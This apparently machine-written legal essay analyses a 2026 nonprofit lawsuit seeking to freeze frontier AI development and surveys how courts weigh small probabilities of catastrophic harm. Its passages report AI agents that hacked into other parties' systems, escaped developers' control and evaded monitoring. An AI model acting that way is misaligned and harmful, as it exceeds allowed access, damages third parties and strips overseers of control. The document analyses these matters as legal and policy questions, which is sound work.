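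Nuisance law fits the hacking incidents better than criminal law. California's computer crime statute generally requires someone to access a computer knowingly and without permission, and the companies can say that no employee knew what the agents were doing. Nuisance does not require intent to harm. A factory that accidentally leaks fumes into a neighborhood can be a nuisance, and the plaintiffs could argue that a laboratory that leaks hacking agents is similar.

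Possible extinction is much harder to describe as a nuisance. California courts can stop a nuisance before it does damage, but they have generally required more than a fear that it might. In *Sierra Club v. Exxon Mobil*, environmental nonprofits combined the same two theories, public nuisance and unfair competition, in a suit over plastic pollution. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part, Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of that case go ahead. But plastic was already in California's environment, while the most serious allegation against the AI companies concerns something that has not happened.

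The plaintiffs can also argue that the companies' conduct is "unfair" even if it breaks no other law. California's appeals courts disagree on what "unfair" means in consumer suits. Under one test, a judge weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness. For frontier AI, this could mean weighing a disputed chance of extinction against the value of new medicines and software, which most judges would prefer not to do. Another test requires the plaintiff to tie the unfairness to a policy the legislature has already adopted. The nonprofits could point to the concern about catastrophic risk in SB 53. The companies would reply that the legislature chose to address that risk through disclosure and did not order anyone to stop.

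### Standing under the Unfair Competition Law

Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public, even if the business practice they challenged had not affected them. That year, the state's voters limited private suits to people who had lost money or property because of the practice. The California Supreme Court has since called this requirement "substantially narrower than federal standing". Defense lawyers quoted that passage against the plaintiffs in another case involving OpenAI, in a brief reposted by HackerNoon. A person who only fears dying in an AI catastrophe has not lost money or property, so they cannot sue under this law.

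The nonprofits base their argument on money they have already spent. Swenson reports that they say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models. For example, a child-safety group that moved an employee earning $90,000 a year from a social media campaign to work on AI agents for three months would have spent $22,500 in salary on the new problem.

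This theory has a good precedent. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue a health insurer because its staff had spent time responding to the insurer's treatment of doctors. The court set three conditions:

- The organization must have had a genuine mission before the dispute began.
- The practice must threaten that mission.
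- The spending must be separate from the cost of suing or preparing to sue.

A federal court would probably have been less receptive, since the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing". This may be one reason the nonprofits sued in state court under state law.

The companies can still challenge the theory. They could argue that the Alliance for Secure AI diverted no resources, because working on AI safety is its purpose. That argument is weaker against a consumer group such as Public Citizen, which has many other causes. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) specifically mentions that the Irreplaceable Education Fund shifted resources. One plaintiff with standing would generally be enough to keep the case going, although each company could demand proof that its own conduct caused the spending.

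If the theory works, the plaintiffs would avoid the problem that defeated Walter Wagner's suit over the particle collider. Wagner had to show a credible threat that the world would end, while the nonprofits have to show only that they reasonably spent staff time, perhaps just a few thousand dollars' worth, on a threat to their mission. That would allow them to bring the case, but to win it they would still have to prove that the companies' conduct is unlawful or unfair and that a court should stop it.

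### The companies' own statements as evidence

The plaintiffs rely heavily on what the companies and their leaders have said about AI. The main statements differ in how directly they concern extinction and in how much they prove:

| Source | Statement in the complaint | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, June 2015 | AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" | Altman was probably joking |
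| Altman, February 2015 | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's "continued existence" | OpenAI did not exist yet |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, 2023 | AI has the potential for "civilization destruction" | No probability |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, 2025 | About a 25% risk that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" | Does not specify extinction |
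| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AGI could cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity" | Says what could happen, not how likely it is |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | All insurers together might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident | A warning to investors, and not about extinction |

They also quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on the need to keep control of superintelligence so that it does not endanger people. His statement is milder than the others, and many supporters of AI development would agree with it.

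The best-known quotation is also one of the weakest as evidence. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* quotes Altman as saying that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". The nonprofits' version, taken from an article by a Stanford research institute, lacks the words "sort of". The Scientific American writer, who had filed an earlier federal lawsuit to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company could show they were safe, conceded that Altman was probably joking. Altman's written statement from February 2015 is better evidence because it is plainly serious.

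California's rules of evidence normally exclude statements made outside court, with an exception for statements used against a party that were made by the party itself or by someone authorized to speak for it. Amodei's estimate and Anthropic's warning to investors should qualify for this exception fairly easily. OpenAI could object to both of Altman's 2015 statements because he made them before the company was founded that December and so could not have been speaking for it. Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon", which the plaintiffs also quote, dates from 2014, when SpaceX had no AI division.

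If a judge admits all the statements, they are strong evidence that the companies knew their work might be dangerous, but much weaker evidence of some other things. Knowledge of danger matters in a nuisance case. In 2017, for example, a California appeals court held three companies responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous.

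The statements are much weaker evidence of how likely a disaster is. Amodei's 25% is an opinion, and a chief executive has no special way to observe the probability of an unprecedented event. "Knowing" about extinction from AI mostly means taking a possibility seriously, unlike knowing that lead paint had already poisoned children. The plaintiffs seem to recognize this, since they also allege that science and independent experts support the companies' warnings. They will need those experts to testify if the case goes to trial.

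Anthropic's warning to investors deserves particular caution because it appeared in a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Lawyers try to list every risk in these documents, since investors who lose money can sue over a danger the company failed to mention. A restaurant chain might warn of food poisoning in the same way without admitting that its food is unsafe. Still, a company that has told investors a catastrophic incident is a serious risk would have difficulty arguing in court that the idea is absurd.

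In April, Musk's lawyer, Molo, told a federal judge that extinction from AI was a real risk. Seven months later, SpaceX, which Musk runs, became a defendant in a lawsuit based partly on that risk. Molo's statement is not evidence against SpaceX, but the nonprofits could ask Musk under oath whether he agrees with it.

By mid-November, the companies had not publicly responded to the plaintiffs' use of these statements. They could argue that warning people about a danger is responsible, and that punishing candor in court will discourage executives from speaking openly. This is a real concern, because laws such as SB 53 depend on companies being honest about risk. But a company should not be able to protect itself from a lawsuit by announcing beforehand that its product is dangerous. Judges could sensibly compromise by using such statements as evidence of what a company knew and requiring independent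 evidence of how large the risk is.

### A freeze on more capable systems

According to EconoTimes, the plaintiffs want an order barring each company from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than its most capable one on the day the plaintiffs sued. The order would also stop the companies from using AI to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

This order would not do much about the incidents at the start of the complaint. The companies could go on using whatever models they had on November 12, including any that had hacked into other people's systems. Someone who only wanted to prevent another break-in would ask for better containment and monitoring of existing models. A freeze on capabilities makes sense only if the danger grows as models become more capable. The plaintiffs argue that it does, calling today's systems "the least capable they will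 ever be".

The lawsuit therefore relies on extinction more than its list of unlawful practices suggests. The incidents help the plaintiffs get into court and show that control has failed, but the plaintiffs need the prediction of much worse harm to justify a freeze. The rest of the title of Public Citizen's press release, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction. That is probably wise, since a judge who doubts that AI could kill everyone might still believe that a more capable model could help terrorists kill thousands. A risk of that size might justify some kind of order, though perhaps not one that covers every kind of improvement.

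The first part of the order would also be hard to apply. If a new model is better at mathematics but worse at hacking, the companies and the plaintiffs could disagree about whether it is more capable. A company that breaks a court order can be punished for contempt, so the order has to be clear about what it forbids. The plaintiffs could solve this by specifying tests or a limit on computing power, as several of the bills and treaties do.

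Each company would have its own limit, set by its best model that day, so the others could not legally catch up with the leader. The order would also not apply to developers that the plaintiffs did not sue, including those in China. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) notes that the Trump administration has so far avoided large-scale regulation for fear of harming the country's ability to compete with China.

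The word "autonomously" in the second part is ambiguous. An AI system that plans experiments, runs them and decides what to try next is clearly covered. But if an engineer has to approve each experiment with a click, the company could say that a person is directing the research, even if the engineer never rejects one.

Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* (2026) says the freeze would last until safety guardrails and public accountability are in place. This makes it sound less drastic, but someone would have to decide when the guardrails were good enough. If the judge decided, the court would in effect be regulating the AI industry.

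State governments have asked for narrower orders against OpenAI. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and Claims Journal reported in November that the request was still pending. Eight other states, which sued in October over harm to ChatGPT's users, want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. The order Florida requested would be the easiest for a court to supervise, because the judge could leave the technical decisions to the outside overseers.

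### Obstacles to an injunction

Even before the nonprofits sued, lawyers were skeptical of this kind of case. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* asks whether anyone can sue to prevent an AI disaster, and its headline gives the lawyers' answer as "Not So Fast". Hetzscholdt also thinks the injunction is much harder to justify than the claim that AI has real safety problems, because proof of a serious risk does not establish a court's authority to suspend a whole category of technology.

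The court's authority may be the nonprofit plaintiffs' biggest problem. California judges can decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would require them to make complex economic policy or do the work of a regulator. Deciding how capable AI is allowed to become fits that description almost exactly. The companies can also argue that state politicians have already considered the matter, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and the legislature then passed SB 53 without SB 1047's release ban. The plaintiffs are asking a judge for something stricter than SB 1047, which would have let companies keep developing more capable models if they took precautions.

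The plaintiffs can reply that judges have always dealt with nuisances that legislators failed to regulate. They write in their complaint that no other industry may treat its development of products "that could kill us all" as inevitable. The legislature has also never said that companies may let their agents hack other people's computers, so an order against that would not contradict any legislative decision. The reply is persuasive for the incidents but much less so for a general freeze.

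To stop development before a trial, the plaintiffs will need a preliminary injunction. California judges consider how likely the plaintiffs are to win, and weigh the harm the plaintiffs would suffer without an order against the harm an order would do to the defendants. Strength on one point can make up for weakness on the other. Plaintiffs who fear an enormous harm therefore have an easier time under this test than under the stricter federal one, but they must still have some realistic chance of winning. Judges would also have to consider the harm to the companies, which could lose billions of dollars under an order.

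After Florida's request, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had paused some of the work at issue, the training of its most capable models, until it had additional safeguards in place. OpenAI could tell the judge in San Francisco that the pause makes an order unnecessary, but the plaintiffs could answer that a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. They could also cite the pause as evidence that a company can stop such work for a while without collapsing.

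Some company leaders' public support for slowing down has led a group of AI users to sue four of the five companies, all but Meta, that are also being sued for developing AI too fast. The users claim that the four companies' public agreement to "pace the frontier" breaks competition law, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. A freeze imposed by a judge would be safer for the companies under competition law than one they arranged themselves, because companies that obey a court order are not conspiring with one another.

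### Where the case stood in December 2026

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. Pusateri did comment on Florida's suit, saying that governments should set safety standards for the whole industry, "not just one company". OpenAI would have a harder time making that objection to the nonprofits' suit, which also names most of its main American competitors.

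No defendant had filed a response by November 13, according to Bot Mutiny. Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies, seek halt to new AI model* (2026) reported no ruling on November 18. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. The thirtieth day after November 12 is a Saturday, so the earliest deadline would be Monday, December 14, though large companies often get extensions.

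The companies will probably first ask the judge to dismiss the case. At that stage, a California judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. The first important ruling could therefore settle whether the nonprofits have standing and whether a court may order a freeze, before anyone has to present evidence that AI could cause human extinction.

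## How courts weigh small probabilities of very large harms

If the nonprofits' suit against the AI companies survives, a judge in San Francisco will have to decide how much weight to give a disputed chance of disaster. Earlier rulings offer limited guidance. In the extinction cases, judges mostly considered whether the danger was credible, immediate or coherently explained, and none multiplied the probability of the disaster by the number of deaths. Legal scholars have proposed more formal methods, but these give very different answers depending on whose lives count and who supplies the numbers.

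### The tests compared

| Case | How likely the harm must be | Evidence | Who had the burden of proof | Order sought and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mine near a railroad (US, 1946) | The odds could be against it | Testimony that the slope might slip | Railroad | Stop the mining: granted |
| Kalkar (Germany, 1978) | Anything "practical reason" does not exclude | Current science and technology | Reactor operator, when seeking a license | Strike down the licensing law: refused |
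| Benzene (US, 1980) | "Significant" | Support from reputable scientists | Regulator | Cancel the new limit: granted |
| Pfizer (EU, 2002) | More than "purely hypothetical" | As thorough an assessment as circumstances allow | Regulator | Cancel the ban: refused |
| Mothers for Peace (US, 2006) | No minimum | An assessment in words is enough | Regulator, to justify not studying the risk | A study of terrorism: granted |
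| Sancho (US, 2010) | A "credible threat" | More than "potential adverse consequences" | Plaintiffs | Halt US involvement in the collider: refused |
| German collider case (2010) | Lower as the harm grows | A coherent account of how the disaster would happen | Complainant | Make Germany press for a limit on the collider's energy: refused |
| Kaufmyn (US, 2026) | Immediate | Proof of all six elements of necessity | Defendant | Acquittal: refused |
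| Nonprofits v. AI companies (US, 2026) | Undecided | Undecided | Plaintiffs | Freeze on more capable AI: pending |

Of the challengers who sought more protection from a danger, only the railroad and Mothers for Peace have won. The railroad's case involved a familiar danger, a landslide caused by mining. Mothers for Peace cited a more speculative danger but asked only for a study, which costs far less than closing a plant. Judges seem to accept weaker evidence when the order they are asked to make would cost little, but this pattern is tentative because it comes from only nine cases under different laws.

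### Whether a larger harm lowers the required probability

German courts say openly that the more severe a possible harm is, the less probable it must be to justify preventive action. The International Court of Justice requires more care as either the probability or the severity of a harm rises. Some American judges have reasoned the same way. In a mining case, the trial judge refused to order a halt because a deadly landslide would have required an unlikely coincidence. The appeals court conceded "that the odds are against it" but stopped the mining anyway. Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) cites the case as proof that US courts can already stop conduct that threatens a catastrophe, even without a statute.

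In US federal court, someone who fears an enormous but improbable disaster will usually fail the tests for standing and a preliminary injunction before a judge considers how many people might die. In California's courts, however, a very serious harm can partly make up for a weaker case when a plaintiff seeks a preliminary injunction.

A sliding scale also can't be the only test. Suppose a court would act on a one in 1,000 chance of killing 100 people, which is 0.1 expected deaths. If the required probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the court must act on a one in 83 billion chance of extinction. No scientist could exclude a risk that small, which is why the German court also demanded a coherent account of the disaster.

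### Learned Hand's formula

Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, proposed the best-known formula for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand reasoned that failing to take a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L,$$

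where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the accident and $L$ is the loss it would cause.

With 8.3 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction equals 8,300 expected deaths, and a one-in-100-million chance equals 83. US agencies typically value preventing one death at around $13 million. At that value, removing the larger risk is worth about $108 billion and the smaller one about $1.1 billion.

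Suppose an AI company could remove the risk by delaying a model, at a cost of $10 billion. Under Hand's formula, the company would be negligent to go ahead if the probability were one in a million, but not if it were one in 100 million. Experts probably couldn't tell these two probabilities apart.

Hand had similar doubts about ordinary accidents. In a 1949 case he wrote that people could in theory estimate the probability of an accident if they had statistics, but that they never have them. Most American juries never hear the formula and instead consider what a reasonable person would have done.

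### Counting future generations

The formula's result also depends on whether $L$ includes people who would otherwise be born in the future. About 130 million people are born each year. The table shows the expected loss of life under four ways of counting.

| Who counts | Lives lost in an extinction | At one in a million | At one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8.3 billion | 8,300 | 83 |
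| Also future births, discounted by 3% a year | 12.6 billion | 12,600 | 126 |
| Also future births, if other dangers carry a one in 1,000 chance of extinction each year | 138 billion | 138,000 | 1,380 |
| Ten quadrillion future people, Bostrom's figure for a billion more years on Earth | $10^{16}$ | 10 billion | 100 million |

Counting everyone who might live over the next billion years makes the smaller risk more than a million times worse. But with a 3% discount rate, which is common in US regulation, all future generations together count for about half as much as the people alive today.

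The yearly chance of extinction from other causes acts like a discount rate, because it reduces the number of people likely to be born later. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows that this can weaken the case for prevention. If other dangers had a one in 100 chance of causing extinction each year, the expected number of future births would fall from 130 billion to 13 billion, so preventing any single catastrophe would save fewer people. The mathematics is sound, but it would make a strange legal defense, because an AI company would be arguing that its risk mattered less on the grounds that nuclear war might cause extinction anyway.

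Courts have little experience valuing people who will never exist, and a judge would probably count only those alive now. That is usually enough to support precautions against extinction, since 8,300 expected deaths would justify very expensive ones if the probability were reliable.

### Posner's case for cost-benefit analysis

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in *Catastrophe* (2004) that governments neglect unlikely disasters and should subject them to cost-benefit analysis. He estimated the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion by assigning a deliberately low $50,000 to each of the six billion lives then in being and doubling the total to allow for future generations. He assumed that the RHIC collider had a one in ten million chance of causing disaster each year, so its expected cost was $60 million a year, a serious amount for a machine that cost about $600 million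 to build.

Posner also proposed working backward from what a government spends on preventing a disaster to the probability that its spending implies. If a government spends $6 million a year to eliminate a danger that would cost $600 trillion, it is acting as if the annual probability were about one in 100 million. Officials who think the probability is higher should spend more. This version is more useful because it shows what the government is assuming without requiring anyone to know the true probability.

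One objection is that the numbers are invented. At $13 million per life, extinction would cost $108 quadrillion, 180 times Posner's figure, and the probabilities are even less certain. In a paper on cost-benefit analysis, the legal scholar Daniel Farber warns that leaving out a catastrophe because nobody can quantify it could seriously skew the result. Analysts can instead consider several scenarios and look for a policy that does tolerably well in all of them.

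Johnson (2022), in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, objects that the most important probability, the chance that the experts have made a mistake, can't be quantified. Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments uses this chance as an input but doesn't provide a way to estimate it. Johnson proposes that judges investigate the assessors instead, and adds fraud and faked results to the earlier list of things to look for. That would help a judge decide how far to trust a safety report. But it would not produce a probability for Hand's formula, so the judge would still have to decide how much doubt justifies an order.

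### Probability thresholds and tiny risks

Under any method that multiplies probability by loss, a tiny probability of a large enough loss can outweigh every other consideration. In "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian", Lewis (2023) gives the example of a $10^{-20}$ chance of a benefit worth $10^{40}$, which has the same expected value as a certain benefit worth $10^{20}$. If a court used such a method, a plaintiff could answer every doubt about the probability by assuming a larger future population.

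One remedy is to ignore probabilities below a very small cutoff. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, finds that US regulators often use such cutoffs. The best-known is a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer, and agencies often treat lower risks as negligible. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends ignoring small probabilities, an approach some philosophers consider doomed.

In *Probability Thresholds* (2007), the law professor Jonathan Masur criticized the practice of ignoring risks below a set probability. The basic problem is that such a threshold takes no account of the size of the harm. A court that ignored every risk below one in a million would consider a 1.1-in-a-million chance of killing ten people but not a 0.9-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, which amounts to about 7,500 expected deaths.

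Thresholds also allow small risks to add up. If 1,000 laboratories each run an experiment with an independent one-in-two-million chance of causing extinction, every experiment passes, but together they carry a risk of about one in 2,000.

But free speech law gives judges a good reason to want thresholds. They protect people from officials who exaggerate a disaster, though they may also lead courts to disregard a real one. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the overthrow of the government. It used another formula of Hand's, weighing the "gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability". Under that formula, even a remote chance of revolution could justify prison because the evil was so grave. In 1969 the Court adopted a much stricter test, under which the government can punish people for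 advocating crime only if they intend to cause imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed.

Lewis argues that a one-in-a-million risk is not negligible, because people routinely take precautions against risks of that size. Cycling 35 miles carries roughly that chance of death, and cyclists wear helmets. This is a good reply to the claim that extinction from AI is too improbable to consider, since even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 is thousands of times higher. A better objection is that these probabilities are unreliable. A threshold does not solve that problem, because the judge would still have to decide whether the risk exceeds it.

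### Sunstein's catastrophic harm precautionary principle

The strong form of the precautionary principle requires regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls it "literally paralyzing" because every choice, including doing nothing, carries some risk. If a country closes its nuclear plants to avoid a meltdown and burns more coal instead, the added air pollution will kill people.

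Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, nevertheless defends precautions against worst cases when the possible harm is catastrophic. People sometimes don't appreciate the expected value of such losses, and politicians may delay because the costs come now and the benefits much later. Sunstein also relies on a distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. When nobody can assign probabilities, one possible rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

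Maximin works best when only one option could end in catastrophe. If a laboratory could run an experiment at low energy with no danger, or at high energy with an unknown chance of destroying the Earth, under maximin it should choose low energy. The rule is harder to apply to AI, because stopping AI development might leave humanity less able to survive some other threat. Suppose a freeze lowered the chance of extinction from AI by one in a million, but delayed a defense against engineered pandemics that would have lowered the total chance of extinction by two in a million. The freeze would make extinction more likely overall. Extinction is the worst outcome of both options, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either, and the decision again depends on probabilities.

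Sunstein's principle suits judges less well than legislatures and regulators, which can compare many dangers at once and revise a precaution that turns out to be harmful. A judge hears about one danger from the parties in one case. The principle could still give a court reviewing a regulator a reason to uphold a reasonable precaution when the probability is unknown.

### Why damages cannot deter extinction

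Negligence law normally encourages care by making people pay for the harm they cause. That incentive fails for extinction, since no one would be left to sue or to pay. It also works poorly for catastrophes that people survive. A company worth $50 billion that caused $5 trillion in damage could pay at most 1% of it, and its owners would lose no more than if the damage had been $50 billion.

Some scholars want courts to be more willing to award damages on the basis of probability. Pressman (2026), in *Probabilistic Tort Law*, starts from the "loss of chance" rule, which many US states apply in malpractice cases. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of survival, a doctor's negligence cuts it to 10%, and the patient dies. Under the traditional rule, the family gets nothing, because the patient would probably have died anyway. Under the loss of chance rule, the family can recover damages for the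 30-percentage-point drop in the patient's chance of survival.

Pressman would extend partial damages to all tort cases (civil suits over wrongful injury). If the evidence showed a 30% chance that an AI company had caused a pandemic, the company would pay 30% of the damages instead of nothing. That would make companies take more care over disasters whose causes are hard to prove. But the original rule deals with a patient who has already died, and a rule for dividing up past losses does little about a disaster that nobody survives.

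### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making AI companies pay for the risk of catastrophe before it happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the much larger disaster that the same conduct could have caused. If $p_X$ is the probability of the catastrophe, $L$ is the loss from it and $p_A$ is the probability of the smaller accident, a simple version of the extra payment is

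$$D=\frac{p_X L}{p_A}.$$

Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and does $50 million of damage to a hospital's computers. The developer's carelessness had a 1% chance of causing such an accident and a one-in-100-million chance of causing extinction. At $13 million per life, the expected loss from extinction is about $1.1 billion. Since the developer pays only in the 1% of cases where an accident happens, the punitive damages must be 100 times that, or $108 billion.

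If the chance of extinction were one in a million, the bill would be $10.8 trillion, more than 12 times what OpenAI was worth at the time of Musk's trial. The proposal therefore works best for fairly small catastrophic risks, or where accidents are common enough to spread the cost. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes the version Weil presented in early 2026, which also requires companies to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. That version includes strict liability, so victims would not have to prove that a company was careless. Insurance would help with ordinary accidents, but insurers can't pay $10.8 trillion either.

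A company might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it could stop its agents from damaging hospitals but do nothing about their ability to evade monitoring. Weil acknowledges this problem and would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways to prevent the small accident would also tend to reduce the larger risk. This limit is sensible, but lawyers would argue about it in every case.

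US constitutional law is a bigger obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm, which would limit them in the hospital case to less than $500 million. Four years later it held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Weil's damages would far exceed the first limit and be based mostly on possible harm to the rest of humanity. A legislature could try to avoid these rulings by charging companies a fee for risk, but that would be regulation rather than tort law.

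Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung consider liability useful mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that companies impose risks on other people without bearing the full cost. Weil's reply is persuasive for harms that companies can pay for, but van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung have the better argument about extinction, because a regulator can require precautions without waiting for an accident or asking a jury to put a price on the loss. *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* supports them with the more general point that some federal safety rules demand more precaution than a cost-benefit test would justify, because money can't repair certain injuries.

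The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is close to the kind of accident Weil has in mind, since it did limited damage but involved a failure of control that could do much more harm in a stronger model. Hugging Face would also be a more conventional plaintiff than the four nonprofits, because it could sue over an intrusion into its own systems.

### Whether future generations could sue

Most of the people Bostrom counts as losing their lives to extinction do not exist yet. The legal scholars Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed 516 legal academics at leading universities in English-speaking and common-law countries about whether the law can and should protect future generations. About 89% of the participants were professors.

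According to a summary by Riley Harris, more than two-thirds of the academics thought people living in the next 100 years have a legal basis to sue in at least some cases, and more than half thought the same of people living after that. On average, they thought the law gives future generations about a third of the protection it should, though they would still protect the present generation more.

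About 74% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that law can help people living more than a century from now, and 41% thought it could help people a thousand years away. Fewer respondents thought legal action could help with AI (56%) than with other dangers such as climate change (84%).

These answers show what legal academics find arguable better than they show what a court would accept. Around 80% of the sample described themselves as at least somewhat liberal, and judges may be more cautious. The survey also predates the AI break-ins of 2026, so the figure for AI may have changed. Harris notes that about a third of the world's constitutions mention future generations, but courts have not enforced those protections, and that no country explicitly lets future generations sue. The closest precedent may be a 1993 decision in which the Philippine Supreme Court allowed children to challenge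 logging permits on behalf of themselves and unborn generations.

Even if courts granted future generations standing in an extinction case, a lawyer representing the people of 2200 would still have to explain how an AI system could prevent them from existing, using the same disputed evidence as a plaintiff alive today.
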